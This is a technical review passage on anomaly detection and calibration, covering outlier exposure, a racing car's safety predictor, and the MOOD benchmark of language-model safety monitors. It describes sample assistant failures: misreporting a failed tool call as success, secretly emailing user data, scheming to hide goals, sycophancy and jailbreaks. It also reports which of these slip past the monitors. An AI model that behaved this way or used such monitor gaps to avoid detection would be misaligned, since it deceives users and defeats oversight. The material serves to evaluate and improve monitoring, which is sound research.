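$\mathcal{H}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of detectors that do as well as possible on the training data, $h^*$ is an ideal detector for all outliers, and $\epsilon$ is how often a detector in the set disagrees with $h^*$ on the test data. The term is therefore the highest disagreement rate of any detector in the set. Training on a new kind of outlier can remove detectors from the set but not add any, so this rate cannot increase.

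Suppose four detectors are perfect on nominal images and fog, but miss 0%, 10%, 30% and 60% of the faults in a test. Adding frost images to the training rules out the detectors that miss 10% and 60%, so the worst possible result improves from 60% to 30%. But if training on fog alone had produced the detector that misses 10%, and training on both produces the one that misses 30%, the actual error has tripled. The theorem limits how large the error can be, but doesn't guarantee that it will fall. The limit also applies to the error over all outliers together, so it is consistent with the table, where trousers became harder to detect while the average improved.

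The proof needs several assumptions. The substitutes must be a subset of the outliers that can really occur, which is doubtful for a recording that pairs one drive's images with another drive's commands. The more varied set must contain everything in the old one. Training must produce a detector close to the best possible one. Some network of the permitted kind must also be able to fit all the data almost perfectly, which Yao and colleagues justify with a theorem about how well neural networks can approximate other functions. A calibrator with two weights lacks that flexibility, so training it on a new kind of anomaly can worsen its fit to the old ones.

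Their experiments tested variety and quantity separately. For a 100-class image classifier, they took outliers from 1,000 categories. When they cut the number of images to a tenth but kept all the categories, detection hardly changed. When they reduced the categories from 1,000 to 100 but kept the number of images the same, detection became clearly worse for every method they tested.

They also created new outliers by blending pairs of existing ones. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of unfamiliar images without blending and 12.6% with random blends. Their full method, which gives more weight to outliers the network still classifies as familiar, reduced this to 8.5%. Adding Gaussian noise to the outliers raised the error rate to 19.9%. Noise makes the images differ from one another but doesn't change what they depict.

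Training outliers drawn from many categories may still cover only one kind of novelty. A test on larger photographs used 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar ones and took outliers from the other 800. Outlier exposure reduced the share of wrongly accepted images from 70.4% to 59.1% on the test sets closest to the familiar classes. On more distant test sets, such as textures, the share barely changed, going from 54.5% to 55.0%.

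### Useful features differ between anomalies

Li and colleagues found that a score that suits one anomaly may not suit another because different features reveal them. They computed Mahalanobis distances from the internal features of networks trained on ImageNet, then looked for the combinations of features that best revealed a particular unfamiliar dataset. Using only those combinations improved the AUROC on that dataset by more than ten percentage points on average. But in a vision transformer, the 32 combinations chosen for one set of unfamiliar objects were considerably worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Using substitute anomalies to choose a score's inputs therefore carries much the same risk as training the score on them.

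Giving the classifier an extra "unseen" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It correctly placed bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier itself less robust. Li and colleagues trained a ten-class network with and without it, then tested both versions on covariate shift, meaning familiar kinds of object that look different because of, for example, blur, fog or a different source of photographs. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%, although it improved detection of new kinds of object on most test sets. It had probably lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of unusual images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

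Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to keep the loss of accuracy on unaltered images negligible, but that accuracy is a poor check for this problem. Li and colleagues also saw a loss on unaltered images, perhaps because they trained with outliers for 100 passes through the data, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned finished image classifiers for ten. A safety predictor trained in this way could stop working on a foggy track. Freezing the predictor, as in the car, avoids the problem.

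### When substitutes should help

For a calibrator on top of fixed scores, a substitute has to resemble the future fault in its scores and in how unreliable it makes the predictor. It doesn't have to look like the fault. Suppose all the substitutes are visual and never raise the dynamics score. Then the training data contain no evidence for a nonzero weight $w_\delta$ on that score. If the weight is zero and a steering fault later raises the dynamics score to 1 while the perception score stays at 0, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.88 with the earlier illustrative settings, the same as in nominal driving. With a weight of 1, it would become 0.67. More visual corruptions of this kind would not fix the problem, but a few recordings with mismatched commands might, if they raise the dynamics score about as much as real steering faults do.

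The substitutes also need to cover a range of severity, and the size of an edit is a poor measure of severity. In the ImageNet tests of Tomani and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy fell from 75% on unaltered images to 57% at the strongest brightness setting, but to 6% at the strongest contrast setting. Spacing the strengths by their effect on accuracy, as they did for their training noise, avoids filling the training data with edits that barely affect accuracy or almost eliminate it. The data should also include moderate faults. If the car's training data contained only perception scores near 0 and 1, with fitted temperatures of 1.5 and 4.08, the formula would assign a temperature of 2.47 to a score of 0.5, whether or not that suited moderate faults.

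The learned part can safely be more flexible if it trains on more kinds of anomaly, and this matters more than the number of examples. Training on 600 shirts, all a single kind of anomaly, made a deep network much worse at finding boots and trousers, even though its average performance improved. The car's calibrator runs much less risk of this because it has only two weights to fit to 11 kinds of perturbation. Isotonic regression had many more steps to fit and still transferred well from a single kind of noise, but its only input was the classifier's confidence. Each score that an engineer adds as an input gives the calibrator another way to tell the training anomalies apart, so it needs more kinds of anomaly to train on.

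## Language-model monitors tested on failures withheld from training

To test fairly whether a monitor detects new failures, researchers need failures that its training data did not contain. These are hard to find for language models because developers train safety classifiers on very large collections of harmful conversations, which may already include almost any misbehaviour a researcher thinks of.

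Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately limited set of conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), consists of this training set and seven test sets of failures that the training set leaves out. They fine-tuned pre-trained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe. The unsafe conversations in the training set contain ordinary harmful answers, such as a reply that ranks countries by the intelligence of their people.

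The models' pretraining data probably included web text about jailbreaks and insecure code, so the withheld failures may not be new to the models even though they were left out of the safety training.

### Seven withheld failures

- Jailbreaks: the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it or presenting it as fiction.
- Missing tools: the assistant calls a tool that doesn't fit the request, or misreports the result. In one conversation a playlist tool returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
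- Hidden tool calls: the assistant makes an extra call without telling the user. While checking whether 17 is prime, it also emails the user's stored data to someone.
- Insecure code: the assistant writes code with a security hole, such as a database query that an attacker can rewrite.
- Scheming: the assistant's visible notes reveal a harmful goal and a plan to hide it from the user.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user far beyond ordinary encouragement.
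- Controlling: the assistant gives subtly harmful advice that makes the user easier to exploit later.

In six of the seven, the assistant's behavior is at fault, and the user's message may be innocent. Jailbreaks are the exception, and their labels are debatable. In one published example, the user sends an encoded request for ways to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, but the assistant harmlessly describes how such systems work. Recall on the jailbreak set therefore partly measures whether a monitor detects the trick rather than harm.

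To check whether the withheld failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues wrote rules defining each failure and used a language model to judge which conversations met them. In each test set, between 92.8% and 100% of the conversations met the rules. In the classifiers' training data, the share was below 3% for every failure except controlling, where it was 7.8%. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. They also compared the length and reading difficulty of the conversations, which overlapped enough that neither would reveal the failures.

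The audit shows that training contained few examples of each failure as the rules define it, but not how different the failures look to a classifier. The classifier based on Gemma 2 9B caught 82.7% of the controlling conversations without any training on them, not far below its 90.8% for familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Bad advice seems to resemble the harmful answers in the training data no matter who it is meant to hurt.

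### Adding an anomaly score to the classifier

Each monitor gives a conversation $x$ a score $S(x)$ and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raise a false alarm, and then measure recall, the share of a withheld failure that the monitor catches:

$$\Pr(S(x) > t \mid \text{familiar, safe}) = 0.01, \qquad \text{recall} = \Pr(S(x) > t \mid \text{withheld failure})$$

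The threshold doesn't depend on the withheld failures, so an operator could set it before encountering any of them. But it limits false alarms only on familiar conversations.

They then added an anomaly score to the classifier's score. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's last-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. Another uses the perplexity of a language model that they had fine-tuned on safe conversations. The combined score is a weighted sum:

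$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{classifier}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

The anomaly score's weight $\lambda$ has to correct for different scales, because Mahalanobis distances typically lie between 50 and 100 and the classifier's scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and they use no withheld failures to choose it.

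The following scores are illustrative, with $\lambda = 0.1$, a threshold of 0 for the classifier alone and a threshold of 5 for the sum:

| Conversation | Classifier | Distance | Sum | Alarm from the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | −4 | 60 | 2 | No |
| Familiar and unsafe | 3 | 65 | 9.5 | Yes |
| New failure | −1 | 95 | 8.5 | Yes |
| New but harmless | −4 | 95 | 5.5 | Yes |

The weighted sum catches the new failure that the classifier alone would miss, but it also flags the harmless conversation. In an unfamiliar situation, the racing car's calibrator lowers confidence by moving the prediction towards 0.5. The weighted sum raises the danger score instead, so harmless novelty causes more false alarms here.

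### What the combination caught

The main results come from Gemma 2 9B. Average recall was 38.8% for the classifier alone, 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with both anomaly scores. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every version catches about 91% of the time. The last row of the table leaves them out:

| Recall (%) | Classifier | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
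|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the seven withheld failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

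The anomaly scores improved detection most for jailbreaks and scheming, which the classifier already caught fairly often, and only a little for the three failures it almost always missed. At this threshold, a monitor that flagged conversations at random would catch 1% of the cases of any failure, so none of the four versions was much better than chance on insecure code.

Mahalanobis distance improved average recall for all six base models, by between 2.6 and 7.6 percentage points (again counting the familiar unsafe set). With both anomaly scores, a monitor based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a classifier about 20 times its size. The benefit was larger when Feng and colleagues allowed more false alarms. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the classifier based on Gemma 2 9B caught 33.7% on average and the three combinations in the table caught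 between 34.9% and 36.0%. At 2%, the classifier caught 44.1% and the combinations caught between 48.2% and 56.3%.

Two other approaches did worse. An ensemble of five classifiers averaged 37.1%, because its members' scores rarely differed much, even on unfamiliar conversations. Models that rated each conversation against a written set of principles averaged 18.2%. They sometimes gave safe conversations low ratings, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a strict threshold that missed most failures.

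One design choice may have benefited from the test data. Feng and colleagues tried six ways of computing the Mahalanobis distance and published a comparison of them on the withheld failures. The version they chose, which uses the classifier's activations at the last token, averaged 44.8%. The other five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely better than using no anomaly score. There is good reason to expect the chosen version to work best, since the classifier makes its decision from that token. It also had the highest recall on familiar unsafe conversations, but by only 0.2 points. Familiar data alone might therefore have led to the same choice, but the gain from Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on that choice.

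In late May 2026, the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* listed only the same nine methods on Gemma 2 9B, all dated 18 May. Most of the results matched the paper, but the monitor with Mahalanobis distance had 17.4% recall on missing tools, instead of the paper's 2.7%. This moved it into first place, just ahead of the monitor with both anomaly scores. The leaderboard included no explanation for the change.

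### Harmless Swahili and hidden tool calls

MOOD also contains an eighth test set, made up of harmless conversations in Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

The same Mahalanobis monitor caught only 8.5% of the hidden tool calls, in which an assistant might send a user's private data to a stranger. It therefore responded far more strongly to a change of language than to serious misconduct in English. Equal distances don't carry equal risk here, so sufficiency fails.

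Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define the normal range of activations. False alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose the detector has 10,000 familiar conversations with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction in the activations, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance there from 1 to about

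$$1 + \frac{20}{10{,}000} \times 100^2 = 21$$

The standard deviation becomes 4.6, so a Swahili conversation is about 22 standard deviations away instead of 100. If all other directions together contribute a distance of 60, the total distance falls from $\sqrt{60^2 + 100^2} = 117$ to $\sqrt{60^2 + 22^2} = 64$, which is close to the distance of a familiar conversation. The other directions barely change, which is consistent with the unchanged average recall.

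The correction would also make a harmful conversation in Swahili look more familiar, so the monitor would depend more on a classifier with hardly any training in that language. MOOD doesn't measure this effect. The unchanged average covers only the familiar unsafe conversations and the seven withheld failures, and none of these sets consists of harmful Swahili conversations. Developers also have to notice each kind of unfamiliar but harmless conversation before they can correct for it. Feng and colleagues argue that the correction is easy once someone has verified that the flagged conversations are benign, and the Swahili result supports them for one clearly defined group.

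### Where the activations lie

To explain why the Mahalanobis distance works better for some failures, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the largest Qwen classifier in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, but insecure code and the two tool failures lay further from it. According to Feng and colleagues, the distance helps more with those three failures because the conversations differ more from the familiar ones.

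This holds for relative gains, which are large when the starting point is close to zero. In percentage points, the pattern reverses. With the large Qwen model, recall rose from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.0% to 0.4% on hidden tool calls, but from 55.7% to 62.2% on sycophancy and from 86.3% to 92.5% on controlling. If most of the insecure code were far from the safe conversations in the full activation space, the monitor should have caught much more than 3% of it.

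Feng and colleagues also offer a better explanation for the misses. A network may not represent distinctions it did not need in training, as Li and colleagues found with dogs and cats. A classifier can learn to separate harmful answers from harmless ones without representing whether a tool returned the result the assistant reported. Two conversations that differ in this way can then produce almost the same activations.

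The familiar data also include ordinary tool use. The project's software page, *MOOD Bench*, lists function calls alongside helpful and harmless conversations in the set used to calibrate each monitor. A hidden call has the same format as a legitimate one, so the presence of a call isn't unusual by itself.

Perplexity misses tool failures for a different reason. It depends on the average surprise per token across the whole conversation, and only a few tokens in a tool failure are surprising. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 2, giving a perplexity of $e^2 = 7.4$. If five tokens in a false tool call have a surprise of 8 instead, the average rises to 2.15 and the perplexity to only 8.6. In a sycophantic reply where half the tokens have a surprise of 4, the average is 3 and the perplexity is 20. A short lie is therefore harder to detect in a longer conversation.

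### Does more varied training help?

Developers train their own classifiers on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows, and that variety might be enough for the classifiers to generalise. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the withheld failures to the training data and measured recall on the rest. Adding hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. But these two failures are closely related, so the result is weak evidence about whether variety helps with unrelated failures.

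They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. In the "union" version, they trained six classifiers for each test failure, adding a different one of the six other failures to the training data each time, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" version, they trained a single classifier with all six added. Both versions can benefit if the test failure resembles one of the others, but only the all-but-one classifier can learn from the combination, so higher recall for that classifier would suggest that training on a variety of failures itself helps.

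The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Recall (%) | Original classifier | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |

Training on varied failures clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. On the other failures, the two versions performed similarly or the union did better. But the comparison favours the union, because each of its six classifiers has its own 1% false-alarm rate, and together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The all-but-one classifier is limited to 1%, so its successes are stronger evidence than its losses.

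The gain on scheming appeared with all six base models. The gain on hidden tool calls appeared with all three Gemma models but not with the largest Qwen model, where all-but-one training caught 0.5% of hidden calls and the union caught 3.9%. On missing tools, the same Qwen model caught 7.3% after all-but-one training, against 27.8% for the union. Insecure code remained hard to detect throughout, and the best result for all-but-one training was 10.2%, with Gemma 2 27B. Training on extra failures can also make a classifier worse. With the smallest Gemma model, all-but-one training lowered recall on controlling conversations from 72.0% to 68.6%.

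Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone. Yao and colleagues' theorem on variety is consistent with such mixed results.

### A detector trained only on safe text

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much more uniform results for T3, a detector trained on no harmful examples. According to the paper, a single model trained on safe English text works across specialised subjects and at least 14 languages. On harmful prompts from the RTP-LX collection, one version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. On policy violations in five areas, including programming and human resources, it scored between 0.962 and 0.998. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to a "language-agnostic geometric signature" of harmful content.

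T3 differs from MOOD in both its score and its test. It uses three separate text-embedding models, each of which turns a prompt into a point and places texts with similar meanings close together. In each model's space, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, with a radius equal to the distance to that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Two statistics describe whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it.

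The other two statistics use a ball around the new prompt itself. Its radius is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other *test* prompts, and the statistics describe whether the ball contains any safe reference prompts and what share of them. The first of these is called coverage. For a new prompt at position $y$ and reference prompts at positions $x_i$,

$$\text{coverage}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert x_i - y \rVert < r_k(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

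where $r_k(y)$ is the radius of the ball. T3 then measures how unusual the resulting 12 numbers are compared with those of safe prompts.

Coverage depends on which other prompts are in the test. Suppose a hateful message is 0.7 from the nearest safe reference prompt. In a test with thousands of similar messages, its $k$-th nearest neighbour may be 0.4 away, so the ball around the message that reaches this neighbour contains no reference prompt and coverage is 0. If the same message arrives among ordinary requests, its $k$-th nearest neighbour may be 0.8 away. Coverage is then 1, and the message looks more typical. An operator who receives one attack among many harmless requests may therefore get worse results than the benchmarks suggest.

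Ganguly and colleagues measured how much these two statistics contribute. With all four statistics, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts raised false alarms on between 0.1% and 1.6% of safe prompts, depending on the benchmark. Without the two that use other test prompts, the false-alarm rate rose to between 21% and 35%. The AUROC was still between 0.949 and 0.967, so the remaining statistics carry information, but the very low false-alarm rates depend mostly on the test batch. An operator also could not set this threshold in advance, because it depends on the harmful prompts in each test, whereas MOOD's depends only on familiar safe conversations.

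The test design matters even more for the claim about languages, because the harmful prompts come from multilingual benchmarks and the safe ones from a separate general collection. A detector could therefore do well by recognising a foreign language or a benchmark's style rather than harm. Language can't be the whole explanation, since the English prompts in RTP-LX gave an AUROC of 0.980, but they too come from a different source than the safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues did not test harmless prompts from those benchmarks. If Feng and colleagues had tested only harmful Swahili against familiar safe English, their Mahalanobis monitor would probably have looked almost perfect as well.

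Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which the safe and harmful text came from the same source, a collection of paired responses where people had preferred one to the other. They counted the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They argue that this test is unfairly hard because the preferred responses also contain a lot of toxic text and the responses in each pair are nearly identical. Their objection is reasonable, but it leaves open how T3 would perform on safe and harmful text that share a source and differ more clearly.

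OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and safe prompts that sound alarming, comes closer to such a test. T3's two versions had AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934 on it. At the threshold that caught 95% of the toxic prompts, they falsely flagged 22% and 25% of the safe ones. But Ganguly and colleagues had first retrained T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench. The result therefore shows that T3 can learn to recognise an unusual kind of safe prompt from examples, much as the MOOD monitor did with Swahili, but not that it can do so without them.

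T3's results also varied much more across attacks than across languages. The version that scored steadily on RTP-LX scored 0.958 on the harmful requests in AdvBench, 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. It reached a higher AUROC, 0.978, on HILL, a set of attacks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. But that test had only 46 attacks, and its safe prompts again came from a different source. Testing T3 on harmless questions in the same student style would show whether it had detected the hidden intent or only the unusual phrasing.

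## Why a lower calibration error does not prove transfer

The main evidence for transfer on the racing car is that the predictor's calibration error fell under four faults absent from training. The error can fall even if the predictor has learned nothing about those faults, because raising the temperature moves every prediction towards 0.5, which is nearly right on average when about half the moments are safe.

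Suppose that during a fault, a predictor gives a 0.95 probability of safety for half the moments and 0.05 for the rest. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second turn out to be safe, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.375. Dividing all the log-odds by 5 changes the two outputs to 0.64 and 0.36 and cuts the ECE to 0.07. But the predictor is no better at telling safe moments from dangerous ones, because its AUROC is still 0.58.

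### A forecast that ignores the camera

In the extreme case, a forecaster returns 0.5 for every moment. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that a calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between the average forecast and the share of positive outcomes. For a constant forecast, the error equals that gap. Mao and colleagues do not report this comparison, but the constant's errors follow from the safe shares they publish:

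| Fault | Safe frames | ECE, constant 0.5 | ECE, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 63.4% | 0.134 | 0.165 |
| Blur | 70.7% | 0.207 | 0.098 |
| Steering bias | 47.6% | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| Latency | 42.6% | 0.074 | 0.127 |
| Mean | – | 0.110 | 0.116 |

The constant prediction of 0.5 has the lower error on three of the four faults. Any constant between 0.476 and 0.634 would have the same mean error as 0.5, because moving the constant within that range brings it closer to two of the faults' shares of safe frames and takes it further from the other two by the same amount. The range includes 0.525, the share of safe frames in nominal driving, which an engineer could know before any fault occurred.

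The calculation is rough because it uses the shares of all frames, whereas Mao and colleagues score predictions at several horizons, and only for moments with enough earlier frames to compute the anomaly scores. If the safe share among those moments differs by one percentage point, the constant's error for that fault changes by 0.01. The difference between 0.110 and 0.116 is therefore too small to matter. But the constant also has a much lower error than density-aware calibration (0.184) and the fixed temperature (0.218). The study's ranking of methods could therefore reflect how far each one moved the predictions towards the middle.

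Mao and colleagues obtained the same ranking with two variants of the ECE. One puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and the other averages the errors for the safe and unsafe classes. Neither solves the problem, because the constant would have about the same error on both.

In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove more generally that replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never increases the measured error, for the ECE or any other calibration measure known before their paper. The ECE can't rise because overestimates in some bins cancel underestimates in others once all the predictions share a bin. So under every fault, the car's calibrator would have had an equal or lower ECE if it had returned its own average output every time. They propose a measure without this flaw, which splits the predictions at a cut-off, squares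 the total error on each side and averages over all cut-offs. A forecaster minimises the expected value of this measure by giving the true probabilities.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, compared temperature scaling with a constant confidence on a real image classifier. Temperature scaling lowered the classifier's ECE from 9.4% to 2.6%. Giving every prediction the same confidence, an estimate of the classifier's overall accuracy, lowered the ECE to 0.2% without changing any of the predicted classes. But the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was higher with the constant confidence (1.45) than with temperature scaling (0.57).

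### What the constant cannot do

The car's method can still be useful even though a constant matches its ECE. A constant has an AUROC of 0.5 under every fault, so an operator relying on it would have to slow the car always or never. The frozen predictor's AUROC was between 0.676 and 0.774. The temperature step doesn't change its safe-or-unsafe predictions, so the final output probably keeps much of the predictor's ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. But Mao and colleagues tabulate the safety AUROC only for the frozen predictor, not for the calibrated output.

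The published errors also show that the method did not always return the same probability. If it had, its errors on blur and latency would add up to at least 0.281, the difference between the two safe shares. They add up to 0.225, so its average prediction must have been at least 0.056 higher in the blurred drives than in the latency drives. The 0.056 figure assumes that the ECE compares probabilities of safety with safe shares, not confidence in the verdict with accuracy. A constant's errors are the same either way. The difference in average predictions could come entirely from the frozen predictor, so it is not evidence that the anomaly scores helped.

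### The missing control

The comparison with other calibrators has a separate weakness. Mao and colleagues fitted the method's two weights on pooled nominal and perturbed recordings, but they do not say whether any of the baselines had access to the perturbed ones. A temperature fitted only on clean data cannot reflect how much less reliable the predictor becomes under a fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling on clean satellite images left one model's ECE under moderate cloud at 0.403, compared with 0.400 before. If the baselines were fitted only on clean data, beating them may show only that perturbed recordings are useful for fitting a calibrator.

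The study needs one more baseline, a constant temperature fitted to the same pool, with the same averaging over altered images but no anomaly scores. This baseline might do well. The perception score is clipped at 1 and may stay there for much of a faulty drive, in which case the full method would behave almost like a higher constant temperature. The main results cover only faulty drives, where a high constant temperature would have its full benefit. It would probably do worse on nominal drives, but the full method's nominal ECE of 0.121 isn't hard to match.

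Earlier work leaves the control's likely performance uncertain. When Tomani and colleagues fitted a plain temperature on noisy photographs instead of clean ones, the error under other changes fell for nine of 11 networks and rose for two. If the control's ECE on the car were about 0.116, the lower ECE would not be evidence that the anomaly scores carry information about risk. If its ECE stayed well above that, the scores would probably be helping to identify which predictions deserve less confidence. Shuffling the scores between moments would be a stricter test.

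### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Lower is better. It splits into three parts. Let $w_b$ be the share of moments that receive prediction $p_b$, let $\bar y_b$ be the safe share among them, and let $\bar y$ be the safe share overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b (p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b (\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

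Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate moments with different risks. Uncertainty depends only on the test data.

In the dark drives, 63.4% of the frames are safe, so the uncertainty is 0.634 × 0.366 = 0.2320 for every forecaster. Mao and colleagues do not publish the individual predictions, so take an illustrative forecaster with two outputs. It returns 0.935 for 60% of the moments, of which 77% turn out safe, and 0.265 for the other 40%, of which 43% do. This gives it the full method's ECE in darkness (0.165) and the frozen predictor's average AUROC there (0.676). The table compares it with two constants and with a recalibrated version of itself:

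| Forecast in darkness | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.0180 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Always 0.634 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2320 | 0.657 | 0.500 |
| 0.935 or 0.265 | 0.165 | 0.0272 | 0.0277 | 0.2315 | 0.707 | 0.676 |
| 0.77 or 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.0277 | 0.2043 | 0.597 | 0.676 |

The constant 0.5 has a better ECE than the forecaster that returns 0.935 or 0.265, but a worse Brier score. That forecaster's Brier score is only slightly better than that of the constant 0.634, because its overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of its resolution. Recalibration can recover that benefit for the forecaster but not for a constant, which has no resolution. The Brier score alone doesn't show this difference, so researchers should also report its calibration and resolution terms.

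Resolution is also the part most relevant to the anomaly scores. Scaling by a single temperature keeps different predictions different, so it leaves the resolution unchanged. If the full method had a higher resolution than the frozen predictor, the gain would have to come from the scores or from averaging over altered images. Calibration checks cannot detect a change in resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that any predictor that compresses its input into a single score can lose information about the outcome, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

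Uncertainty varies between the faults, from 0.207 for blur to 0.249 for steering bias. A lower Brier score on blur than on steering bias could therefore just mean that the blurred drives were easier to forecast. A better test compares the predictor's score on each fault with the score of a constant forecast equal to the safe share for that fault.

For their earlier predictor, Mao and colleagues reported the Brier score alongside the ECE, and the version with the lower ECE sometimes had the higher Brier score. For predictions 90 frames ahead on the donkey car, one calibrated version had an ECE of 0.032 and a Brier score of 0.138, while another had an ECE of 0.146 and a Brier score of 0.095. These figures need some caution because the table also pairs a Brier score of 0.004 with an ECE of 0.129. A Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE on the same data, which in this case is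 0.017.

### False alarms, misses and ranking

Log loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster gives a 0.935 probability of safety and the moment turns out unsafe, the penalty is 2.73, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5. These large penalties give the overconfident forecaster in the table a worse log loss than a constant forecast of 0.5, although its Brier score is better.

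*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Brier score and log loss both average the cost of false alarms and misses over all ratios between the two costs. The Brier score weights these ratios equally (up to a constant factor), while log loss gives more weight to extreme ones. Log loss is therefore more informative if a crash is far worse than a needless slowdown. The paper also derives versions that average only over a plausible range of ratios.

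If the operator knows how bad each kind of error is, it is simpler to add up the losses. Suppose a missed danger is twice as bad as a needless slowdown, which counts as a loss of 1. The car should then slow whenever the predicted risk exceeds one third. With the constant forecast of 0.5 it always slows, for a loss of 63.4 per 100 dark moments. The forecaster that returns a safety probability of 0.935 or 0.265 causes 17.2 needless slowdowns and misses 13.8 dangers, for a loss of 17.2 + 2 × 13.8 = 44.8. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should slow at any risk above 0.2. The constant forecast still has a loss of 63.4, but the other forecaster's loss is now 72.4 because it gives 60 of the 100 moments a risk of only 0.065 when the true risk is 0.23.

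AUROC is useful here because a constant forecast cannot score above 0.5, but researchers should compute it separately for each fault. Suppose a forecaster returns 0.7 for every blurred frame and 0.4 for every latency frame. It cannot rank frames within either fault, but its AUROC on the pooled frames would be 0.63 because the blurred drives were safer.

### The case for ECE

A system that acts on the stated probability needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. If the car slows whenever the probability of safety falls below 0.8, two predictors with the same AUROC can make it behave very differently. Lower calibration error directly helps such a system. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that an operator who acts on the stated probabilities loses at most the ECE compared with one who interprets the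 same predictions in the best possible way. This loss is measured per decision, on a scale where the losses from one false alarm and one miss add up to 1.

In the dark drives, with misses weighted four times as heavily as slowdowns, the overconfident forecaster's average loss is 0.145 per moment on this scale. The best use of its predictions is to slow the car every time, which would reduce the loss to 0.127. The avoidable loss is therefore 0.018, well within the limit of 0.165. The guarantee doesn't depend on why the ECE is low. A calibrator that only removes unjustified confidence can prevent bad decisions even if it has learned nothing specific about the fault.

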